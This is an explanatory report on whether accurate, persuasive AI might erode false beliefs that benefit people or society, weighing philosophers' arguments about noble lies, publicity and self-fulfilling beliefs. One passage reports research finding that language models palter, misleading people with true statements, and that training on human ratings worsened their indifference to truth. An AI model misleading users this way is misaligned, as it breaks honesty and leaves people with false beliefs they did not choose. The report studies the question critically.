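# Could truthful, persuasive AI erode false beliefs that help society?

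## Which beliefs are at stake, and how accurate correction could do harm

In this report, a useful false belief is one that benefits the believer or other people and is either false or held with more confidence than the evidence allows. A patient's trust in a treatment can be such a belief, as can citizens' trust in a flattering version of their country's past. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether societies need these beliefs. The debate now matters in practice because AI systems can give accurate answers, in conversation, to almost anyone who asks. If they talk large numbers of people out of useful false beliefs, health or cooperation could suffer.

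Suppose a woman with arthritis in one knee has taken glucosamine, an over-the-counter supplement for joint pain, for six months. Her knee hurts less than it did, and she walks to work again. She asks an AI system whether glucosamine works.

*Glucosamine for knee osteoarthritis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 systematic reviews, most of them of low quality. On one standard pain scale, glucosamine reduced pain by 0.36 standard deviations more than a placebo, a smallish effect. Another scale showed no significant difference in pain, and there was no clear gain in how well people could use the joint. The effects found were at or below the smallest change that patients would count as worthwhile. A European panel strongly recommends the prescription form, while the American College of Rheumatology advises against glucosamine.

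The truthful answer is roughly that glucosamine probably helps a little, perhaps too little to notice, and that the studies are poor. But she has noticed a difference. The trials compared glucosamine with a dummy pill, and patients on dummy pills often improve too, partly because arthritis pain comes and goes and perhaps partly because they expect to improve. If expectation is contributing to her relief, a truthful answer may reduce it, though it may also save her the price of the pills.

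### Correction, manipulation and paltering

Accurate correction means changing someone's belief by giving them true and relevant information, without deception. The belief the person ends up with matters as much as what they read. If a patient is truthfully told that her treatment is "barely better than placebo" and concludes that her pain never eased, she has replaced one false belief with another.

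*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion works openly through reason, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The review treats deception as manipulation that induces false beliefs. A person who has been rationally persuaded understands why her view changed and can endorse the change. An AI system that turned the woman against glucosamine by playing on her fear of looking gullible would be manipulating her, even if it were right about the pills.

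Paltering, which is misleading someone with statements that are each true, falls between the two. Someone could palter for or against glucosamine. "A 2026 review found a statistically significant reduction in pain" is true and would leave her overconfident. "The American College of Rheumatology advises against it" is also true, but it omits the European panel's opposite advice. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Laws against false statements may not cover paltering. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a federal statute against false statements to the bank-deposit insurer does not apply to statements that are misleading but not false.

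AI systems do palter, meaning they mislead with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' indifference to truth, lists paltering as one of four forms of the problem, alongside empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. Its tests, which included 2,400 scenarios, indicated that a common method of training models, using human ratings of their answers, made the indifference significantly worse. Models released since mid-2025 may do better. Even so, the worry about useful false beliefs would remain, because it concerns what honest systems do.

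### Four kinds of useful belief

How much damage an honest answer can do depends on the sort of belief it meets.

A self-fulfilling belief becomes true because enough people hold it. The classic illustration is a fictional bank run in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948). In 1932, a false rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails, although it would otherwise have lasted for many years. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that prompts behaviour which then makes the account true. He contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no influence on its orbit.

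Merton was interested in the rumour, but the useful belief in his story is the depositors' confidence, which the rumour destroyed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank owes its depositors $100 million and owns loans and other assets worth more than that, but could raise only $30 million in a day. If depositors expect withdrawals to stay below $30 million, they have no reason to hurry, so few of them withdraw and the expectation proves correct. An expectation that withdrawals will exceed $30 million also proves correct, because it gives depositors a reason to withdraw before others do. Confidence in this bank is therefore accurate as long as depositors share it, and a truthful speaker would have no false belief to correct.

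A true statement could cause a bank run if it reached enough depositors at once and led them to expect others to withdraw. "This bank could not pay everyone tomorrow" is true even on the calmest day, and "withdrawals have doubled since nine o'clock" could be true on a bad morning. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger a norm hazard. He points out that some social norms depend on many people's expectations fitting together, and that true information can disrupt those expectations for the worse. He counts money as such a norm, because what it can do in an economy depends on what people expect others to think of it. He catalogues possible harms but expressly declines to estimate how common or serious they are.

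Other beliefs can help make themselves true through their effect on the person who holds them. Merton gives a harmful example, a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and fails. Faith in a treatment and optimism about a new business may help bring about good outcomes in the same way. The woman's belief in glucosamine combines the claim that her knee will feel better, which expectation may make true, with the claim that glucosamine is the cause, which expectation cannot make true. So her AI system, unlike an honest visitor to the bank, has an actual mistake to point out, but doing so might undo any improvement that came from expectation. Placebo trials are the way to measure how large such effects are.

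Second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe or do, are also at stake. Bostrom observes that people in a society with little corruption may prosper most by being honest and trusting, while people who act the same way in a corrupt society get exploited, so how each person acts depends on what they expect of others. Many people seem to be conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good only if they expect enough others to contribute. In a hypothetical town where 70% of households pay a voluntary levy but residents believe that 90% do, publishing the true figure could start a decline in payments. If residents had believed 50%, the same figure could have raised payments. Confidence in a bank is closely related because it is also confidence about other people, but beliefs about the levy can be checked against last year's payments, which don't depend on what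 anyone believes about them.

False stories about a group or its institutions are the most clearly false of these beliefs. If a country's founders broke treaties, believing that they kept every one does not change what they did, and an AI system with access to the documents can correct the mistake. If such a story helps society, it does so by making people more willing to pay taxes, serve or forgive on behalf of others who share it. Defenders of noble lies, the falsehoods that authorities tell for the public's supposed good, have relied on something like this effect.

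A belief can be useful to a group and do a great deal of harm to everyone it shuts out. Merton applied his idea mainly to race, and one of his examples is white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with little choice but to break strikes, which seemed to prove the unionists right. In industries where unions had since admitted them, he reports, Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared. The belief may well have helped the men inside the union stick together.

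### The argument for harm

The case that accurate AI could destroy something valuable makes four claims about whichever belief is in question:

1. The belief is false, or people hold it with more confidence than the evidence allows.
2. Holding it causes people to behave better, or to fare better.
3. Correction by AI reaches the people who hold it and changes their minds.
4. Nothing equally good takes its place.

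The argument needs all of these claims to be true, and any of them could be false. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument a 24% chance. The 70% is invented and the claims are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. Placebo trials, experiments on tax payment and studies of AI debunking test different claims on the list, and the answer may differ between beliefs about a pill and beliefs in a national myth.

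The premise that these beliefs are false is less certain than it looks. If the woman thinks that glucosamine helps a little, she agrees with a panel of European specialists, and an accurate answer might barely change her view. Confidence in a sound bank is fully justified, yet the bank could still fail if people lost that confidence. For self-fulfilling beliefs like this one, the argument needs a different opening premise, that they stay true only while people hold them. The danger then comes from disturbing a true belief.

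The claim about causes is hard to establish because good beliefs and good behaviour often occur together for other reasons. Patients who have faith in a remedy may also be the ones who keep up their walking. People may trust strangers because strangers have mostly dealt honestly with them. In that case cooperation produces trust, and correcting an exaggerated belief about human honesty would not affect whatever produced the cooperation.

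Merton would have doubted the argument's premise that correction changes minds. He wrote that false ideas about society do not "quietly vanish when confronted with the truth", and he thought education campaigns against racial prejudice would achieve very little by themselves. This was partly because many teachers shared the prejudice, and a schoolteacher in Alabama who argued against it would soon have lost the job. An AI system does not face that risk, and it can address each person's own reasons one at a time. In experiments, conversations with an AI system weakened people's conspiracy beliefs, which suggests that Merton may have been too pessimistic.

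There is little doubt that AI could reach enough people. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026 (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). In October, *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reported that about one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT seeks information. These figures don't show whether people ask about the beliefs in question, but people do ask about treatments. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 22% said they use chatbots to get information about treatments (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

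Questions about the nation and its institutions seem to be rarer. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of American volunteers. Health was the most common main subject, at 10.2%. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8%, but over half of those conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, documents or legal situation. Only 43% of them were about society at large, or roughly one in thirty of all conversations. Volunteers may differ from other users, and even rare questions add up across a billion people, but judging by these figures, AI systems have far more occasion to correct beliefs about medicine than about the founding of the republic.

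The same project offers an ambiguous hint about how people take the answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations, and about four in five of those conversations contained no reaction to what ChatGPT had told them. Users who didn't react may have accepted the answer or not cared much about it. In 80% of disputes, users mostly restated a view they already held, which is closer to what Merton would have predicted.

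People are most likely to forget to check whether anything equally good replaces a lost belief. The woman with the bad knee might drop the supplement and spend the money on physiotherapy, which Li and colleagues call a fundamental treatment, along with exercise and weight control. Or she might drop it, hurt more and stop walking to work. Banks got a replacement for fragile confidence in 1933, when Congress created federal deposit insurance, which gives small savers a reason to leave their money in a bank even if every other depositor panics. Depositors can lose confidence in a day, but this replacement required an act of Congress, which came only after thousands of banks had failed.

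## The case that societies need some false beliefs

Deposit insurance gave savers a reason to stay calm regardless of what other savers believed. Defenders of useful false beliefs doubt that every such belief can be replaced in this way, and some think a society that corrected all its mistakes would be a worse place to live. But several of their arguments are about ignorance or disagreement rather than falsehood, so those arguments give less support to the idea that people need false beliefs.

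### Plato's noble lie and Sidgwick's secret

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates designs an ideal city with a small ruling class, soldiers who assist it, and farmers and craftsmen who supply everybody. To hold the city together, he proposes "one noble lie", which he is embarrassed to tell. The citizens are to believe that they only dreamed their upbringing and education, while the earth was really forming them and their weapons underground until it gave birth to them. They should therefore defend the land as their mother and treat one another as brothers.

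The rest of the story explains rank. God mixed gold into the people who are fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually take after their parents, but golden parents can have a silver or a brass child, and the rulers' chief duty is to watch for this. They must send their own sons to the workshops without pity if the sons have the wrong metal, and promote a farmer's child who has gold. An oracle supposedly foretells that the city will fall when a man of iron or brass guards it.

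Socrates hopes to persuade the rulers themselves, rather than have a cynical elite fool the masses, and would settle for persuading only the rest of the city if that failed. The story also places a heavy demand on the rulers, who may not automatically hand power to their sons. Glaucon thinks the first generation would never believe it, though their sons and later generations might. Socrates replies that even this would do good, because it would make people more inclined to care for the city and one another.

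Plato expected the lie to need support from other rules. A page later, Socrates bans the rulers and soldiers from owning land or touching gold, and makes them eat together, because he thinks rulers with estates would become the citizens' enemies. With these rules in place, it is hard to say how much the false belief would contribute. Shortly before he proposes the lie, Socrates also gets Glaucon to agree that being deceived about the truth is an evil. He is therefore proposing to harm people for the sake of a larger benefit, and his argument depends on how large that benefit is.

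In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked whether the permission to deceive might itself have to stay secret. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he judged acts by how much happiness they produce on balance. He started with exceptions to the rule against lying that a utilitarian could defend in public. For example, you may lie if someone asks how you voted in a secret ballot. If everyone lied about their votes, the worst result would be that people distrusted such answers, and that distrust helps keep the ballot secret.

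Some acts are harmless only because few people do them. One traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. If everyone chose celibacy the human race would end, yet hardly anyone objects to a few celibates, because the desire to marry is strong and will not weaken when people hear that celibacy is allowed. By contrast, people hold back from lying largely because they think it wrong, and once everyone accepted that people may lie when they like, that feeling "must be expected to decay and vanish". So if an occasional lie does good on balance, it may do so only while most people believe that such lies are wrong.

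Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something and recommend it privately even when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. He published this doctrine, though he added that it too should stay fairly secret. He thought such cases must be very rare, because a conscientious person could hardly ever be sure that the example would not spread. Among fully enlightened utilitarians there would be none, since nobody could expect other people to follow a different rule.

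The philosopher Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend it in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept it. For instance, a utilitarian might think that well-off people should give away most of their income, but publicly ask for only a tenth because asking for more would discourage people from giving anything. The public's belief that a tenth is enough would then be useful but, by the utilitarian's own standards, false. Brad Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defending the requirement that moral rules be ones that can be openly acknowledged.

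Sidgwick's argument does little to justify a company having its AI system protect useful false beliefs. The exceptions he allows must be rare and go unnoticed, but a rule for a system with a billion users would apply often and be noticed.

### National myths and free will

Most modern defenders of useful false beliefs want people to leave certain existing beliefs alone, not to tell new lies. David Miller, in *In Defence of Nationality*, accepts that national identities are partly mythical but defends them because large societies of strangers need some source of solidarity. Citizens who feel they belong together may be willing to pay for a stranger's pension without expecting to get the same amount back.

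*Historical Truth, National Myths and Liberal Democracy* (Abizadeh 2004) sets out Miller's reasoning in detail before attacking it. Miller thinks that when we find myths in a national identity, we should ask what they do before we discard them. The myths present ancestors' virtues for people to imitate, and they reassure citizens that their community has deep roots and will outlast them. If a false belief can be shown to support valuable relations between people, it may not be rational to discard it. Ernest Renan, a French scholar whom Abizadeh quotes, warned in 1882 that progress in the study of history is "often a danger to nationality". He said that every French citizen should have forgotten the Saint Bartholomew massacre, in which Catholics killed thousands of Protestants in 1572. An AI system that will discuss the massacre with anyone who asks is a much larger danger of this kind.

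Some national myths would easily survive the discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* cites the Liberty Bell, which did not ring in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776, and Paul Revere, who did not ride all the way from Lexington to Concord. Plenty of Americans know this and still tell the stories as a way of talking about a revolution that did happen. Other myths mislead by leaving people out. The story of a united American rising against the British leaves out the colonists who stayed loyal to Britain and the part played by Black Americans, many of whom fought on the loyalist side. Correcting this myth could improve it, because a national myth is supposed to unite citizens and this one unites only some of them.

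To guard against abuse, Miller distinguishes identities that emerge from open debate, to which every group can contribute, from those that a government imposes by repression and indoctrination. Abizadeh answers that people who debate their country's past are usually arguing about what happened. If the official story is that Hawaii joined the United States voluntarily, and historians show that the United States annexed it by force, native Hawaiians have a claim that no inspiring story can settle. He also doubts that anyone can owe a debt for sacrifices that nobody made. His objection is strong where a myth justifies one group's power over another, but much weaker against the story of the Liberty Bell. Miller's safeguard seems to allow accurate correction by AI, because an identity that would collapse if citizens consulted the archives has not really emerged from open debate.

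Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, argues that illusion about free will is morally necessary. Most people think they could have chosen differently, and that this is why they deserve praise or blame. The strongest version of this ability, called libertarian free will, is the power to make choices that earlier causes do not determine. Smilansky denies that anyone has it. In *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion*, he argues that only some forms of responsibility require it, and that the consequences would be dire if most people stopped believing in it.

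In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, Smilansky (2024) worries that people who don't believe in free will could excuse wrongdoing before they commit it. A man about to cheat his business partner, for example, could know that everyone will later agree he could not have helped it, and use that excuse now to give in to temptation. Smilansky calls this the present danger of the future retrospective excuse. He also fears for the innocent. The rule against punishing them depends on a contrast with people who freely did wrong. If nobody deserves blame, then everybody is equally innocent, and a state has little except usefulness to go on when it decides whom to lock up. He sees a similar threat to gratitude. Suppose a mother makes great sacrifices to bring up her children through decades of poverty, and they feel that she deserves credit for it. If her efforts were only the last links in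 a chain of causes, Smilansky thinks, they could be glad of what happened but could not be grateful to her in the same way.

Opponents have offered replacements, such as explaining to offenders why they did wrong and encouraging them to do better, without blaming them. Smilansky finds these poor substitutes and notes that no known society has tried to live by them. The lack of a trial is a reason for caution, but it is little evidence that they would lead to disaster. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?*, a reply to his earlier work, argues that morality and meaning do not need the illusion and that his view could encourage systematic deception. Psychologists have tried to test experimentally whether people behave worse when they doubt free will.

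It is also unclear what an accurate correction would be in this case. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes fix what they do. Smilansky accepts part of that view. An honest AI system would have to tell the man with the business partner that philosophers disagree, not that science has shown him to be blameless, and this would give him a weaker excuse.

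### Practices that work for reasons nobody knows

Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary anthropologist at Harvard, thinks people have often survived by doing as their ancestors did without knowing why. His best-known example is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that many people in the tropics eat and that contains enough cyanide to poison them. As Nautilus reported in *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* (2016), the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root to separate its fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid for a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. A cook who only wanted to remove the bitter taste and prevent vomiting and diarrhoea could take a short cut and have more time for her children. Henrich argues that her family would begin to show signs of chronic cyanide poisoning years later, and nobody would connect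 them with the short cut.

His other example involves a belief that is plainly false. To decide where to hunt caribou, the Naskapi of Labrador heated a caribou shoulder blade over coals until it cracked, then read the cracks as a map. Caribou learn to avoid places where hunters have recently killed others, so a hunter who returns to the last good spot tends to do badly. Hunters who followed the cracks went in more or less random directions, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. Henrich suggests that the hunters may have been better off not understanding this, because if they had lost faith in the bones, they would probably have fallen back on their own hunches.

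Telling hunters that bones cannot show where caribou are would be true and relevant, but possibly harmful. A fuller correction might do no harm. Hunters who also learned that random directions work better than habit could throw dice, or keep using the bones knowing why they help. The danger is greatest where nobody has yet worked out what a practice does. An AI system may then have good evidence that people's reasons for the practice are false, without knowing that the practice protects them. This risk is Henrich's contribution to the case for useful false beliefs, and it is a better argument than the claim that people need illusions.

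His main example may be weaker than it looks, however. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on manioc, but they point out that the laborious steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, which anyone can notice. Only the final wait seems to need blind faith, so they asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether it changed the taste. She replied that it makes the bread more like sourdough and improves the texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman makes it. Waiting for better bread doesn't take much faith, though Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans could have acquired the preference after copying the practice blindly. They suggest testing this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait. If taste does explain the wait,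 an AI system could correct every mistaken idea that a Tukanoan cook has about manioc and she would still let the dough sit.

### True information that does harm

The norm hazards that Bostrom describes can arise even where nobody believes anything false. A society can settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour (equilibria), and true information can move it from a good one, such as low corruption, to a bad one from which it may be hard to return. Bostrom notes that fear of such shifts is one basis for a conservative outlook, which holds that even questioning a single norm might weaken the others.

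He gives a case in which people cooperate only because there is something they don't know. Suppose, with invented figures, that two traders each earn $10 from an honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns $15 and leaves the partner with nothing, and the partner never deals with the cheat again. While they expect many more deals, cheating is foolish, because it gains $5 once and loses $10 in every later deal. Then someone truthfully tells them that there will be exactly five more deals. Both will cheat in the fifth, because there are no later deals to lose. Since both know this, neither gains anything by being honest in the fourth, so they will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, so they cheat from the first and lose most of the $50 that each could have made. This assumes that both traders care only about money and reason all the way back to the first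 deal, which real traders may not do.

Insurance also depends on people not knowing too much. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) shows how true information can leave everyone who receives it worse off in expectation. His example involved tradable claims to corn, but two farmers can illustrate the point more simply. In a wet summer, a hill farm yields 100 bushels, while a valley farm floods and yields nothing. In a dry summer, the yields are reversed. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and both farmers know it.

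Each farmer will get 50 bushels on average but may get none. An extra bushel matters far more to a hungry household than to one with a full barn, which can be represented simply by scoring each farmer's wellbeing as the square root of the harvest. A harvest of 100 bushels then scores 10, one of 50 scores about 7.1, and a failed harvest scores 0. Without insurance, each farmer's expected score is 5, the average of 10 and 0, which is the same as the score for a guaranteed 25 bushels. If the two farmers agree to split their combined harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 bushels and scores about 7.1.

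Now a perfectly reliable forecaster announces, before the farmers have signed anything, that the summer will be wet. The hill farmer has no reason to sign, since she would be giving away 50 bushels for nothing. She ends up with 100 bushels and the valley farmer with none. Before the announcement, neither could know which of them it would favour, so each faced an even chance of scoring 10 or 0, and their expected score was back to 5. The total amount of corn is the same, but each farmer would have paid up to 25 bushels beforehand to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer concluded, similarly, that a community of cautious people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

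Hirshleifer did not think that this was the usual situation. He found it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded by the time news comes out, and if the farmers sign first, the forecast does no harm. Information is also worth more when people can act on it. If the forecast allowed whichever farmer was facing ruin to plant a different crop, a crop of just over 17 bushels would be enough to make the forecast worth having, even though it would still destroy the insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* uses one economic model to show that public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to share risks, and works out when each effect outweighs the other.

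Neither farmer believed anything false, because an even chance of a wet summer was the right estimate on the evidence they had. Hirshleifer's result is therefore a better argument for a policy on when to release information than for leaving people with false beliefs.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) comes closer to showing that mistakes can be useful, at least for a while. He used computer simulations to study how scientists learn from one another. In models of this type, scientists who start with different opinions each choose between two options, such as an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better. In each round, they use the treatment they currently think is better, then revise their opinions based on their own patients' results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If the new treatment is better but everyone gives up on it, the group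 gets no more evidence about it and never finds out.

Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%. A doctor who tries the new treatment on ten patients still has about a one in four chance of curing four or fewer. If every doctor hears every result, an early run of bad luck can persuade all of them to abandon the better treatment permanently. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours, some will not have heard the bad results and will keep testing, and their later results can bring the others back. Zollman found that in some settings the group was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, although it took longer to reach the right answer.

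Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), ran the models with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of restricting communication mostly disappeared. It appears when the problem is hard, which in these models means few scientists, small experiments and very little difference between the options. With more people or more data, sharing everything does about as well and is quicker. A real community usually cannot tell which situation it is in, so the models give it little reason to restrict communication. Across many models, though, a group does benefit if its members disagree for a time before they settle. Zollman (2025) now describes the relation between networks and belief as quite complex, with a few general lessons.

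Even where the effect is real, the stubborn doctors are useful because they keep collecting evidence, which leads everyone to the truth. Nobody in the model benefits from believing a comforting story. A handful of AI systems could give millions of people the same reading of the same weak evidence at once, leaving too few of them testing the alternative. An AI system could reduce that risk by being accurate about how weak the evidence is.

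### Faster than substitutes can form

People corrected one another long before AI, yet national myths and odd hunting rituals often lasted for generations. To show that AI makes a difference, defenders of useful false beliefs need evidence that it removes beliefs faster than replacements can develop. Smilansky is an exception, because he thinks no replacement for belief in free will would ever be adequate, however long people had to prepare.

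Some substitutes take a very long time to develop. Glaucon thought the noble lie would need a generation to take hold, and Henrich's practices developed over many. Others can be adopted in an afternoon, since the farmers can sign their agreement before the forecast comes out and a Naskapi hunter can pick up a pair of dice. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil) gives one theoretical reason to think speed can do harm. In its model, people who communicate fast all find the best current action and take it. Because nobody tries anything else, the group is slower to notice when conditions change. Similarly, a society that had quickly agreed on the truth about its old practices might have few other practices left to fall back on.

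How far helping declines when a useful false belief erodes depends on how fast people lose the belief and how fast an honest substitute spreads, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60% of citizens help strangers because they believe a flattering national story, and that AI systems talk a tenth of the remaining believers out of it each year. Suppose also that an honest substitute, such as pride in what the country does now, wins over another 2% of all citizens each year, none of whom still believe the story. The share of citizens with either reason to help falls to about 41% after eleven years and takes about 29 years in total to return to 60%. If the substitute spreads twice as fast, the share never falls below about 55% and recovers within ten years.

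## The case that accurate belief serves cooperation better

The citizens in that example needed a substitute because their willingness to help strangers depended on a false story. Critics of useful false beliefs think the harm of this kind of cooperation outweighed its benefits even before anyone corrected the story. People can work together only if they can rely on most of what others tell them, so anyone who spreads a falsehood for one good cause puts other good causes at risk. Accurate beliefs also let people trust only those who deserve it.

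### Policies that nobody could announce

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a way to catch bad policies without adding up their consequences. He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is "incompatible with publicity". Suppose a state intends to break its treaties whenever its survival is at stake. If it said so openly, other states would refuse to ally with it. Kant took the policy's need for secrecy as a sign that it was wrong. A ministry that invented heroic episodes for school history books would also fail this test, because nobody would believe the episodes once the ministry announced its plan.

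The result can depend on how specifically the policy is stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, but that hardly makes the operation unjust. The police could still announce that they sometimes make raids without warning. But almost any policy can pass if it is stated vaguely enough. A company could print "our AI system tells you what is best for you" on its website, but not "our AI system tells you that the founders kept every treaty, although they broke several".

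Kant admitted that passing the test does not make a policy just, since a ruler with overwhelming power does not need to hide his plans. An AI system that bluntly corrected every mistake it found, regardless of the harm, would also pass.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls made openness a part of justice. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They know that the principles will be public, which, as Rawls noted, excludes Plato's noble lie. He also expected a just society to be stable without illusions, because people who grow up under fair institutions tend to become attached to them. He defended this prediction about behaviour with psychological reasoning rather than experiments. In *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker also requires moral rules to be public, and gives a more practical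 explanation, which is that the rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to other people.

Bernard Williams objected to what he called "Government House utilitarianism", in which a few people know the real reasons for a society's rules and everyone else is better off not knowing. The name was partly a joke about colonial governors, who could act on a theory of what was good for the people they ruled without explaining it to them, but he meant the objection seriously. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he described a similar division within a single person. A utilitarian may conclude that the world goes best if people value honesty for its own sake, and try to value it that way himself. But whenever he reflects on his theory, he has to see his own honesty as a means to good results. Williams doubted that anyone could comfortably hold both attitudes.

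In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people good reason not to accept it. Many philosophers find such theories dismaying, but in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) argues that the usual arguments for requiring openness fail. If a secret lie would save lives, critics need to explain what is bad about it, not just reply that nobody could announce it. They have offered four main reasons: exposing the lie loses more trust than the lie gained, the people who choose the lies have interests of their own, false beliefs cannot adjust when conditions change, and the people deceived have not consented.

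### The cost of exposure

Sissela Bok, the philosopher who wrote *Lying* (1978), thinks that liars are poor judges of their own lies. Her argument, as Fullinwider paraphrases it in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, starts with a world where people do not generally tell the truth. People there would have to check everything for themselves, and they could not even learn how, because education depends on believing textbooks. Everyone gains from general honesty, including liars, since a lie works only where people expect the truth. Liars are therefore free riders who benefit from general honesty but leave others to maintain it.

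In *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, Bok (2006) adds that liars tend to overestimate their good will and their chances of escaping detection. She thinks their most serious mistake is to weigh the harms and benefits of each lie in isolation, so that they overlook the damage to their own credibility and judgement, to their profession and to trust in general.

Suppose an official's lie brings a benefit of 10 if nobody discovers it and a loss of 40 if somebody does, and the chance of discovery is 5%. On average the lie gains 7.5, so it looks worth telling. But suppose the official tells ten such lies, each with a separate 5% risk, and the discovery of one discredits them all, so that every lie brings the loss of 40. The chance of at least one discovery is about 40%, and the average result is a loss of about 100. An AI company whose system shaded the truth in millions of conversations would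 be taking this kind of gamble on a much larger scale.

Bok's best example is a lie that President Eisenhower authorised in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. A State Department spokesman insisted that the plane had been on a weather mission. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then released a photograph of the CIA pilot, and Eisenhower had to admit that the claim was false. A summit in Paris collapsed, and Eisenhower later said he had not realised "how high a price we would pay for that lie". Some of the damage probably came from the spying itself, which would have angered Khrushchev even if the United States had admitted it at once.

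Suspicion can do damage even without a proven lie. Peter Singer had defended secrecy in ethics in print, so readers could wonder whether he really believed his modest public advice on giving. The economist Bryan Caplan called that advice a noble lie. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, he says that a later interview with Singer confirmed his explanation.

But exposure can come too late to hurt the liar. Between the two rounds of Russia's 1996 presidential election, Boris Yeltsin had a severe heart attack, and his circle told voters he had a cold. The truth came out only after he had won. Some liars even gain admirers. Oliver North, a White House aide in the 1980s, admitted deceiving Congress about secret arms deals with Iran and became a hero to many Americans. In the journalist Bill Moyers's television interview *Sissela Bok*, Bok suggested that enough people did not care about lies to Iranians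 or to Congress, and so identified with him.

Historical examples may also mislead us about how often lies are exposed, because historians can only study the lies that somebody discovered, and nobody knows how many stayed hidden. AI probably makes secrecy harder, since a system that can read an archive in an afternoon could uncover lies that would once have lasted for generations. If so, Bok's argument against telling new lies is getting stronger. It is weaker against old myths whose inventors are long dead, though the teachers and officials who still repeat them could lose some trust.

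### Who picks the lies

Abizadeh argues that Miller's safeguard for national myths, open debate among citizens, cannot work for myths that people have to believe. If citizens all know they are debating their country's past to agree on the most useful version of it, they have no reason to take anyone's claims about the past as true, and the agreed version will not inspire them. For a myth to inspire people, a few must know the real purpose while the rest think they are taking part in an honest discussion of history and never examine how it works. Where the few have different interests from everyone else, Abizadeh expects them to spread myths that keep them in power.

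Joseph Nye, a political scientist, warns in Project Syndicate that leaders easily convince themselves that they are telling a noble lie for their followers' good. He also thinks that such lies set precedents. President Roosevelt lied about a German attack on the destroyer Greer in 1941, and Nye thinks this set a low bar for President Johnson's embellished account of an attack on American ships in 1964. Johnson's account led to the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and a wider war in Vietnam. During that year's election campaign, according to Bok, Johnson concealed his plans to escalate the war and warned that his opponent might bomb North Vietnam, which Johnson himself did after winning.

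Bok's remedy is for would-be liars to describe the lie beforehand to people of different outlooks and see whether they would accept the reasons for it. Fullinwider retells Bok's example of a recruiter who tested job candidates' references by inventing rumours, such as that a candidate took credit for other people's work. The recruiter was proud of the method and had never imagined being its victim. A candidate could easily have told the recruiter that a false rumour might linger in an employer's mind and keep someone from being promoted.

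But a self-interested motive does not prove that a belief does harm. A government that wants to stay in office may spread a story that also makes citizens kinder to one another. And many useful false beliefs arise without anyone designing them. People in power did not have to invent the idea that glucosamine cures sore knees, for example, though some people profit from it.

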